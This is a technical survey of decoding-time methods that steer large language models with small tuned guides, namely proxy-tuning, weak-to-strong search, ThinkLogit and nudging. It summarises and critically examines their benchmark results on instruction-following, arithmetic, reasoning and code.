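When the target and the guide are the same size, the token-by-token and whole-response versions give the same result, because the untuned models cancel and leave the tuned one. With different sizes, the two versions can disagree. Suppose a response can begin in two ways, which all three models consider equally likely. The second opening always leads to a safe response. After the first, the large model continues badly 90% of the time, the small untuned model 50%, and the small tuned model 10%. Proxy-tuning chooses each opening half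 the time, because the offset is zero at that point. After the first opening, it reduces the large model's rate of bad continuations from 90% to 50%, so a quarter of all responses are bad. The whole-response rule would choose the first opening only about 26% of the time, and 13% of its responses would be bad.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain what the ratio means for a single token. With $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the next token and $s'$ for the text with that token added, they show that

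$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The value $V$ is roughly the reward expected from a given point onward, minus the penalty for drift. The reward usually comes only at the end of a response, so for most tokens the ratio measures how much choosing that token raises $V$. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called an advantage. Rafailov and colleagues apply the result directly to proxy-tuning. The result also explains the example of the two openings, because $V$ is the small model's expected reward and the small model had little trouble after the risky opening.

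*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* measures a similar gap. The researchers wanted GPT-2 to name physicists who were also authors, so they multiplied its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to vague continuations such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of complete strings gave more probability to "Carl Sagan". The whole-string probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's predictions for a single prompt asking for a physicist and author, while the token-level probabilities had a correlation of only 0.090. The test used no ratio and no small guide, so it shows that the error can be large but not how large it is in proxy-tuning.

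### What the strength parameter does

In the reward derivation, raising the ratio to the power $\alpha$ multiplies the implicit reward by $\alpha$, which has the same effect as dividing the drift penalty $\beta$ by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 therefore imitates a model trained with half the penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence for whole responses in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They use it to try out different penalties without retraining, by mixing the logits of a tuned and an untuned model of the same size.

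In one example, they asked two versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At a strength of 0, the output contained instructions. At one sixth, it expressed disapproval but then gave a general overview. At 1, it contained strong advice against making one. At 10, it was still a refusal, but the words ran together and the text began to lose coherence.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with proxy-tuning on TruthfulQA. As they raised the strength of the offset from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers kept rising, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4, probably because a stronger offset makes the model more likely to decline to answer.

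### Scoring longer passages instead of tokens

The implicit reward can also guide a search. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) generate text with the large model alone and use the small tuned and untuned models only to score it. The large model samples several continuations, each a few tokens long. Both small models then compute the log-probability of all the text so far in each version, and the version's score is the tuned model's value minus the untuned model's. The program keeps the highest-scoring versions, extends them, and repeats until the responses are complete.

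In an illustration with a film review, a pair of small models trained to prefer positive reviews scores the continuation "like the fun story" at 5.1 and "found it too long" at 0.4, so the method keeps the first. The large model's predictions never change, so the output always consists of passages it would plausibly have written. The models don't need the same vocabulary, because they exchange text. The method even works on closed models whose probabilities are unavailable.

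Zhou and colleagues compared this search with token-level steering, using GPT-2 guides of 124 million parameters. Token-level steering did best at writing positive film reviews when they chose its strength carefully, but the search did much better at summarizing Reddit posts. They suggest that replacing "hate" with "love" is enough to make a review positive, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

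They also steered models that had already been through instruction tuning, with Zephyr 7B and its version from before preference training as the guides. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own and the score corrects for length. Zhou and colleagues report these win rates:

| Target model | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 13.7% |
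| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% |

The tuned guide alone won only about 10% of the time, yet it improved much stronger models. Token-level steering with the same guides mostly gave results between those of the guide and the target. These results are some of the best evidence that the ratio can carry useful information even when the small model is not worth imitating. But the gains are modest, at 3 to 4 points, and the search has to generate several continuations for each one it keeps.

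### The Llama 2 results

The main test of proxy-tuning used the difference between Llama 2 7B Chat and the untuned 7B model to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. Meta had also released chat versions at those sizes, so Liu and colleagues could compare the steered models with them directly. They report that proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between untuned and chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B, on average over five measures. For each measure, the gap closed is the steered model's gain over the untuned model divided by the chat model's gain. At 70B, this share varies widely between measures.

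| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B steered | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions), win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
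| TruthfulQA, open-ended, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Proxy-tuning almost matched direct training at following instructions and avoiding toxic text. In arithmetic it closed only about half the gap, which is less visible in the average because the 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA raises it. The arithmetic shortfall grew with the size of the target model. At 13B, proxy-tuning closed 77% of the gap on GSM8K, but the larger model gained far more from direct training, and a 7B guide could not supply that extra gain.

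The steered model led on open-ended TruthfulQA because more of its answers were truthful. At 70B, 92.3% were truthful, against 85.8% for the chat model. It was not simply avoiding the questions, since 92.8% of its answers were informative, against 93.8% for the chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, while steering leaves that knowledge intact. This is plausible, but one test of common misconceptions is weak evidence for it.

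The gap is also large because the starting point is very weak. The untuned models received no worked examples, because the chat models had trouble following the format of such examples. Without them, untuned models often fail to answer at all. LLaMA 65B, the predecessor of Llama 2 70B, scored 51% on GSM8K in O'Brien and Lewis's experiments, where the prompt included worked solutions. Much of the rise from 9.6% to 32.0% may therefore come from the model starting to answer the question, and a better prompt might have raised the score further.

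The 7B chat model is a more demanding baseline, because by the same formula it would close about 76% of the gap on average by itself. Measured from that model's scores, steering closed 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The large model added something on every test with room for improvement, but much less than the 88% average suggests.

### Code and single tasks

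Liu and colleagues also tried guides with more specialised training. For programming, they used Code Llama 7B Python, a version of Llama 2 7B with extensive further training on code. For trivia questions and arithmetic, they trained their own 7B guides on the training examples that come with each test. The coding scores are the probability that at least one of ten attempts is correct.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B guide alone | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
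|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

On code, the steered 70B model scored only slightly higher than its 7B guide on one test and lower on the other. The steered 13B model scored lower than the guide on both. The second reading of the rule, in which the large model contributes the difference between 70B and 7B models with general pretraining, is more informative here. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference is of little use to a model that has already specialised. For data science problems, the 7B guide would work better alone.

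The results on single tasks were much better. The steered model beat its guide by 7 points on TriviaQA and 13 on GSM8K, and on TriviaQA it nearly matched a 70B model trained for the task. A large untuned model already recalls facts well, so it mainly needs to learn the form of the answer. The choice of guide mattered a great deal in arithmetic, where the same 70B target scored 53.9% with a 7B guide trained on arithmetic and 32.0% with the 7B chat model.

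The steered models also adopted a strict format from their guides. The GSM8K training solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, and more than 99.7% of the steered outputs did the same, though the large model was not trained on this data.

### What each model contributes

To find out which tokens the offset affects, Liu and colleagues measured how much it raised the untuned 13B model's probability for each token that the steered model preferred. In the equations of GSM8K solutions, the average rise was 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words with the largest increases appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

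"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" concludes that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. The word list supports the claim about style. The equations are weaker evidence, because the result of a sum is easy to predict once the sum is written out. The untuned model may already give that result a high probability, which leaves little for steering to add.

Mitchell and colleagues instead compared the steered model with the small tuned one. The two agreed closely at most tokens but differed sharply at a few, such as the number of calories in an answer about a cup of cauliflower. The small model therefore determined most of the response's form, while the large model affected the facts.

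Their main experiment supports this division. They used three families of models, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, and 512 prompts from two collections of everyday requests and questions. GPT-4 judged how helpful each response was and counted its factual errors. Steering a large untuned model with a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one, and less of the gap in helpfulness. They also steered a small untuned model with a large pair, which mostly improved helpfulness.

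GPT-4, the judge, agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. So GPT-4 was better than hurried human raters, but small differences in these scores mean little.

The close agreement at most tokens also allows faster generation. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the other two models check them all at once. With Llama 2 70B as the target, this raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to as many as 15, without changing the output.

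### Steering closed models with partial scores

In an early test on a closed model, Liu, Sap and colleagues steered Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model. OpenAI's interface at the time returned the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step, and they applied their offset to those tokens alone. The share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%, about the same as with GPT-2.

By the time of the proxy-tuning experiments, the interface for GPT-3.5 showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also could not continue a partly written response, so Liu and colleagues could steer only one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter from A to D, and adjusted only the scores of those letters. The questions came from news quizzes from 2022 and 2023, after GPT-3.5's reported training data ended. They trained the guide, Llama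 2 7B, on articles found by searching for each question.

| Model | Accuracy on recent news |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 28.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the articles | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, steered | 56.5% |

The 2.3-point gain is statistically significant with about 3,500 questions, and it came from a guide much less accurate than the target. However, the training articles were chosen with knowledge of the test questions, which makes the guide better than one trained on general news. The experiment also does not show how a closed model would behave if the offset affected a whole response.

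### Steering across tokenisers

Proxy-tuning doesn't require the models to share a vocabulary if they predict text byte by byte. Hayase and colleagues used this approach to steer an untuned Llama 3.1 8B with the 1B OLMo 2 models from before and after post-training, and the benefit varied between tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B Instruct alone | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
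| AlpacaEval 2 (instruction-following), win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions), accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K result is stronger evidence than its Llama 2 counterpart. The prompt included five worked examples showing the untuned model what kind of answer to give, and steering still added 21 points. The steered model also beat its guide by 25 points, so both models must have contributed. The MMLU prompt had no examples, and the untuned model did little better than guessing among four options, so the steered model's 24-point lead over its guide is more meaningful than its gain over the untuned model.

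Hayase and colleagues conclude that the steered 8B model consistently outperformed its 1B guide, but the two have identical scores on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended instructions, so the 8B model added nothing measurable there. They also give no scores for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of direct training a 1B guide can provide.

Without the vocabulary limit, a team could test a new post-training recipe on a 1B model and apply the resulting offset to larger models from several developers.

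## Proxy-tuning applied to long reasoning: the ThinkLogit experiments

Reasoning models often work through a problem for thousands of tokens before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and going back when they find a mistake. Producing this behavior is a harder test of the logit offset than changing tone or format. The first few words of a response can be enough to produce a refusal, because the target model then continues in the same manner. In a long solution, the offset has to make a word like "Wait" likely whenever the reasoning has actually gone wrong, even though the two small models that produce the offset may be unable to follow the argument. The target model also has to stop reasoning in time to give an answer.

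*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of proxy-tuning on long reasoning. Its method is called ThinkLogit.

### The offset and the retrained guide

ThinkLogit is proxy-tuning with a small reasoning model as the guide. The target is Qwen2.5-32B, an untuned model from Alibaba. The guide is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an untuned model specialised in mathematics, on about 800,000 examples of long reasoning from its much larger R1 model. Training a small model to imitate a larger one's output is called distillation.

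The logit offset is the guide's logits minus those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, usually added at the standard strength of $\alpha = 1$. In one example, the target model's most likely next words without the offset are "Now" and "We". With the offset, "Wait" becomes the most likely, and the text goes on to question the previous step.

The guide learned to reason without reference to this target, so it may disrupt a correct solution or leave a wrong one uncorrected. The ThinkLogit-DPO variant is meant to fix this by training the guide with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Zhang and colleagues had both models attempt hard problems from the MATH training set, then paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Some pairs rank the target's short, correct solution above the guide's long, wrong one, which trains the guide to preserve what the target already does well. The rest rank the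 guide's long, correct solution above the target's short, wrong one, which trains the guide to correct the target's errors.

For a preferred solution $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the implicit reward that also underlies proxy-tuning. In this case, $r$ compares the guide during training with the guide before training. The researchers trained only 78 million parameters on 10,000 pairs, drawn at random from about 55,000, and kept the target frozen.

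### Results on six benchmarks

The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME, AMC and the hardest level of MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each model produced eight solutions per problem, of up to 8,192 tokens each, and the scores are the average percentage correct. The last two columns show two 32B models that were trained directly: s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of long reasoning, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800,000.

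| Test | Target alone | Guide alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
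| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |

ThinkLogit raised the target's average from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%, and ThinkLogit-DPO raised it by a relative 24.2%. Both scored higher than the target and the guide on every test. ThinkLogit closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Proxy-tuning closed far more of the gap, 88%, with Llama 2 chat models, but its guide was larger relative to its target.

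The AIME results rest on few problems. Each year's test has 30, and eight samples per problem make 240 attempts. On AIME 2024, ThinkLogit was correct on 54 attempts, against 35 for the target alone and 39 for the guide alone. On AIME 2025, it was correct on 46 and the guide alone on 45, so adding the 32B target made almost no difference.

The token limit probably also lowered the scores of every model that reasons at length. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.5% on AIME 2024 for the same 1.5B guide, in an evaluation with long outputs. With a higher limit, the small model alone may therefore do better than the steered 32B model did within 8,192 tokens, though the steered model might improve too.

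The extra preference training raised the average on the four mathematics tests only slightly, from 39.8% to 41.5%, and the coding score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference pairs, which were all mathematical. The mix of pairs also mattered. On AMC, training only on pairs that favour the guide's correct solutions gave 57.2%, and training only on pairs that favour the target's gave 51.9%, both below the 62.2% from the guide without preference training.

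### Why longer output is not enough

The steered model writes much more than the unsteered target, and the extra length alone might explain the gain. To check this, the researchers tried budget forcing, which replaces the token that would end the text with "Wait". An earlier version of the study by Zhang and colleagues gives the average lengths.

| | AIME 2025, accuracy | AIME 2025, tokens | AMC 2023, accuracy | AMC 2023, tokens |
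|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| Target with budget forcing | 7.1 | 8,003 | 49.1 | 7,990 |
| ThinkLogit | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |

Budget forcing produced the longest text and the lowest accuracy, often because the model kept restating the same conclusion. Putting an example of long reasoning in the prompt also lengthened the output and reduced accuracy. These comparisons are good evidence that the offset guides what the model writes and doesn't only make it write more.

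In the earlier version, results also depended heavily on when steering began and how strong it was. Steering from the start made the text repetitive and cut the AMC score from 62.2% to 50.9%, so that version left the first 100 tokens unsteered. Changing the strength to 0.5 or 1.5 cut the score to 36.6% or 41.9%, respectively, far below that of the unsteered target. But in the later version, a strength of 1 worked for all six pairs of guide and target without further adjustment.

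Steering over a long text can fail when the model contradicts its earlier work or repeats itself. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile. The steered model correctly worked out that a pile of 21 is a winning position, then listed it as a losing one in its summary. This error hid the repeating pattern that solves the problem, so the model continued pile by pile until it ran out of tokens. In another problem, it repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens and then guessed. Zhang and colleagues suggest weakening the offset when the text starts to loop. Another possible remedy is a learned router that decides at each point whether a reasoning guide should act.

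In a prototype that ran the three models one after another, a steered AIME 2025 solution took about seven times as long as one from the target model alone. Most of the increase came from the longer output, but steering also reduced the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second.

### Other model families and guides trained by reinforcement learning

To steer models from other families, Zhang and colleagues matched each token in one vocabulary in advance to the token with the most similar spelling in the other. The mapping is crude because it doesn't account for words that the models split in different places. Even so, the same 1.5B guide improved the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 percentage points.

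The ThinkLogit experiments also included two guides trained by reinforcement learning. One, trained on a single mathematics problem, scored 13.3% on AIME 2024, yet its offset raised Qwen2.5-32B from 14.6% to 17.5%. The other, DeepScaleR-1.5B, scored 30.0% and raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, already a reasoning model, from 45.8% to 47.5%. Both targets gained 2.9 points on AIME 2025. Each gain amounts to between four and seven more correct answers out of 240, which is too few to be convincing alone, but accuracy rose in all four comparisons.

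At about the same time, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, applied the offset rule to guides trained only by reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that such training changes a small number of important tokens, and tested this by feeding 50 solutions by a trained 32B model to its untuned version, one token at a time. At about 95% of positions, the untuned model's most likely next token was the one the trained model had written. The differences clustered at points where the solution checked a step, changed approach or went back. This supports the hypothesis, but the 95% figure makes the change look smaller than it is, because a solution of 1,000 tokens would contain about 50 differences, and any of them could redirect the rest of the solution.

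The figures below are averages over six mathematics tests, calculated from their results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Guide | Guide alone | 32B target steered |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.3 |
| 7B | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| 14B | 53.5 | 56.2 |

Direct reinforcement learning on the 32B model gave 58.8. Ouyang and colleagues report that steering with the 14B guide closed 84.8% of the gap on average, and steering with the 7B guide closed 63.4%. These results are much better than ThinkLogit's, but the guides are much larger. By the averages above, the 14B guide alone closed about 61% of the gap and the 7B guide about 41%. The steered model outscored its guide by less than 3 points in both cases. The untuned baseline used greedy decoding while the other models sampled, which makes the gains less certain.

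The method also worked on code, where a 7B guide raised a 14B target's average score from 62.1% to 66.5%. An 8B guide raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but only from 0% to 2.8% on AIME 2024.

### Training on the offset instead of adding it

Two studies from 2026 use the same comparison of a small model before and after training to train a larger model. This gives up the advantage of keeping the larger model's weights frozen, but it tests whether the comparison contains anything useful to a model that already reasons well.

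Feng and colleagues let the larger model write solutions and trained it to favour tokens that reinforcement learning had made more likely in a 1.5B model. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 63.1%, although the trained 1.5B model scored only 51.3%. Training the 7B model to directly imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50%.

They also found that training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution worked better than training on the first 6,000. They suggest that the signal becomes unreliable late in a long text, as the writing looks less and less like what the small models would produce. If so, ThinkLogit still depends on the offset late in the text, where the offset is least reliable.

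Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, compared policy differences from several sources. Differences produced by training on a task improved Qwen3-8B by 10 to 32 points on competition mathematics, while those due only to model size changed its score by −1 to +8 points. Differences between Qwen3 models gave almost no benefit to the older Qwen2.5 models. Replacing the untuned Qwen3 model in the pair with a Qwen2.5 one produced gains of 2 to 7 points. These results make ThinkLogit's success with other families look less certain to generalise, although a signal might work at inference time and still be hard to learn from.

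In *Allspark* (2026), a small trained model and a larger frozen one take turns extending the same chain of reasoning, so they exchange only text instead of combining their logits. *Allspark* reports gains both for pairs from the same model family and for pairs from different families.

### Whether the guide supplies the ability or brings it out

The word "elicits" in the title of the ThinkLogit study implies that the large model could already reason at length and only needed prompting. But the small guide model may do part of the reasoning itself. Which explanation is right seems to depend on how the guide learned to reason.

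For guides trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence mostly favours elicitation. Several of these guides improved targets that already outperformed them, which imitation cannot explain. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) found the same with models that read images. A 7B guide that scored 25.3% on MathVision, a visual mathematics benchmark, raised a 32B target from 38.4% to 40.8%, though it lowered a 72B target from 38.1% to 36.2%. In a separate spatial reasoning test, a 2B guide trained by reinforcement learning raised a 7B target's accuracy by 3.6 points. A guide trained on worked examples scored higher than the 2B reinforcement-learning guide when each was tested alone, but it did not improve the target.

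In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found directions in an untuned model's internal activity that produce reasoning behaviours such as checking a result. They used a reasoning model of the same size to decide when to apply them. This closed about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to distilled models. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones, though they acknowledge that their technique may be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

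The main ThinkLogit guide is a distilled model, so the results with it are the hardest to explain as elicitation. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in an untuned model's activations that caused backtracking when added to the reasoning model trained from it, but not when added to the untuned model. This suggests an intermediate possibility, that the large model contains something relevant to backtracking but cannot use it unaided.

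Replacing the 1.5B guide with a 7B one raised ThinkLogit's score on AIME 2024 from 22.5% to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the transfer of specific reasoning abilities, which fits their title poorly. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that the trained small model supplies the capability, because the larger model's gain closely followed the small pair's. However, a better guide could also be better at bringing out what the target already knows.

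A more direct test would compare the steered model with the 7B guide alone under the same token limit, but the ThinkLogit study doesn't report the guide's score. In Feng and colleagues' evaluation with longer outputs, the guide scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, so the 32B target may have contributed little to the 35.8%, or even reduced the guide's accuracy.

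## Nudging: handing over single words when the large model is unsure

Nudging is based on a finding about where tuning changes a model's output. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their aligned versions. The aligned model first answered a request with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's chosen token.

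The base and aligned Llama 2 models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, on average over 1,000 requests. At 92.2% of positions, the aligned model's token was among the base model's top three. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or part of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models usually differed very little on the words that carried the facts. In an answer about dogs, for example, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and then shrank.

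The base model was conditioned on the aligned model's text throughout, so these figures show that it can continue a good answer, but not that it would start one. In nudging, a small aligned model supplies the few words that the base model would not have produced.

Other experiments measure how much of the benefit of tuning comes from such changes in wording. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a base model to imitate the aligned version. That layer turns the network's internal state into logits, so retraining it can change which words the model prefers but not how it processes the text. With Llama 2 7B and 13B, this reproduced all of the improvement in safety, but on average only 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in school arithmetic. In one problem, the retrained model set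 out the steps correctly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) also found that style and formatting improved quickly with about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. If a guide mainly supplies style, nudging should work better for refusals than for difficult problems.

### Finding the right positions

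Lin's comparison needs the large aligned model, which nudging is meant to replace. Fei and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the base model alone, and found one in its uncertainty. They compared Llama 2 70B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B with their aligned versions on 200 requests from each of three datasets. They called a position "alignment-related" if the aligned model's token was not among the base model's top three.

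When Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on GSM8K, it disagreed with its aligned version more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the alignment-related positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

Many of the flagged positions are probably false alarms. If about 6% of all positions are alignment-related, which is roughly in line with Lin's results, then only about half of the flagged positions are alignment-related. At the others, the base model may be choosing between several acceptable words. Handing over to the guide at those positions does little harm if its word is acceptable too.

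Nudging also requires the small aligned model to choose suitable words. Fei and colleagues checked how often the large aligned model's first choice at alignment-related positions was among the small aligned model's top three.

| Aligned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Just-eval-instruct (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
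| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

This is a lenient test, because nudging uses only the small model's first choice. Even so, the OLMo models, which are the closest in size, agreed less than half the time. The size ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a small model can stand in for a large one.

### The algorithm

Nudging has one main setting, the threshold $\gamma$, and repeats these steps:

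1. The base model reads the request and the answer so far, and predicts the next token. If the top token's probability is at least $\gamma$, the program adds that token to the answer and repeats this step.
2. If the probability is below $\gamma$, the guide reads the same request and answer, formatted as it was trained to expect, and writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the guide finishes its answer within those 16 tokens, the program adds all of them and stops.
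4. Otherwise, the program keeps only the guide's first word, discards the rest and returns to step 1.

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, the coach calls back 26 of them, and the question is how many did not make the cut. Llama 2 70B gives the wrong answer, 21, without any working. With Llama 2 13B Chat as the guide, the answer opens with the guide's words "Sure," and "I'd", and the base model continues with an offer to help. When the base model becomes unsure again, the guide adds "So," and "let's". These four words contain no arithmetic, but the base model then starts to work through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17.

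Passing whole words avoids problems caused by differences between tokenisers, and it also helps when both models use the same tokeniser. When Fei and colleagues passed single tokens, the Llama 2 guide usually began with "Sure" and the base model completed it as "Surely", which tended to lead to worse answers.

The 16-token lookahead is there because base models often don't stop after answering. Many write another question and answer that too. The guide has learned when an answer is complete, but the program consults it only when the base model is unsure, so nothing stops a base model that confidently begins a new question. For example, Gemma 2 27B, nudged by the 2B model, refused to explain how to kill someone, then wrote the same request again and refused a second time.

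Two further rules limit repetition. If the base model writes more than 16 tokens in a row that already appear in the answer, the program discards them and hands over to the guide. If the guide supplies the same word three times in a row, the program stops.

### Results on eleven benchmarks

Fei and colleagues published the method in October 2024, and their paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The main experiments cover three arithmetic tests, five commonsense reasoning tests, two symbolic puzzles and MMLU. Each prompt included an instruction to reason step by step but no examples. The table shows the average score over all eleven tests.

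| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Large aligned model | Nudged | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 7B guide | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 105% |
| Gemma 2 27B, 2B guide | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 93% |
| OLMo 7B, 1B guide | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 | 116% |

The nudged Llama 2 and OLMo models scored slightly higher than the large aligned models, but each lead depends on a single test. For Llama 2, that test is Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each turn it over or leave it alone. The large aligned model often answered that the chance was 50%, and scored 38.3 against the nudged model's 57.4. Without Coin Flip, the aligned model leads by 58.6 to 57.9. For OLMo, the test is MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and without it the aligned model leads by 39.8 to 37.8. The results support the claim that nudging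 roughly matches direct tuning on these tests, but not that it does better.

Nudging also beat the guide alone, a harder comparison, by 9.5 to 15.4 points on average. With Llama 2, it beat the guide on all eleven tests. The large base model therefore contributed something that the small aligned model lacked.

The most striking result is on Last Letter Concatenation, where the model has to join the last letters of several names. Gemma 2 27B scored 6.7% and its 2B guide 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%, slightly above the aligned 27B model's 82.0%. In one sample, the base model listed the wrong letters and then generated more puzzles, while the nudged answer went through the names one at a time and got every letter right. The large model could probably already do the task when its answer had a suitable layout.

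But low scores on this test don't always mean that a model can't do the task. The aligned Llama 3 70B scored only 2.7% because it wrote the letters as capitals. When Fei and colleagues ignored capitalization, its score rose to 94%.

Nudging achieved these results with the guide supplying only about 10% of the tokens in most tests, and about 5% with Gemma 2. Most of these tokens were formatting, such as "1.", or words that introduce the next part of an answer, such as "Here".

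### How much of the gain is repaired format

The base models' scores are suspiciously low, as they were in the Llama 2 tests of proxy-tuning. Gemma 2 27B got 17.7% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. When asked which of four people was an entrepreneur, it added dozens of business leaders to the list of options and never chose one. In another test, it wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on until it ran out of tokens. In a problem about sharing cherries, it wrote eight questions about the task, answered them in order and reached the token limit just before the final result.

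The scoring made this worse in arithmetic, because a program took the last number in the output as the answer. A model that solved the problem and then generated another problem could lose credit.

The models' developers report much higher scores for the same base models. Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the GSM8K score for the 70B model. Google's *Model Page* for Gemma gives scores from prompts with worked examples (5 for GSM8K and MMLU, 25 for ARC-Challenge).

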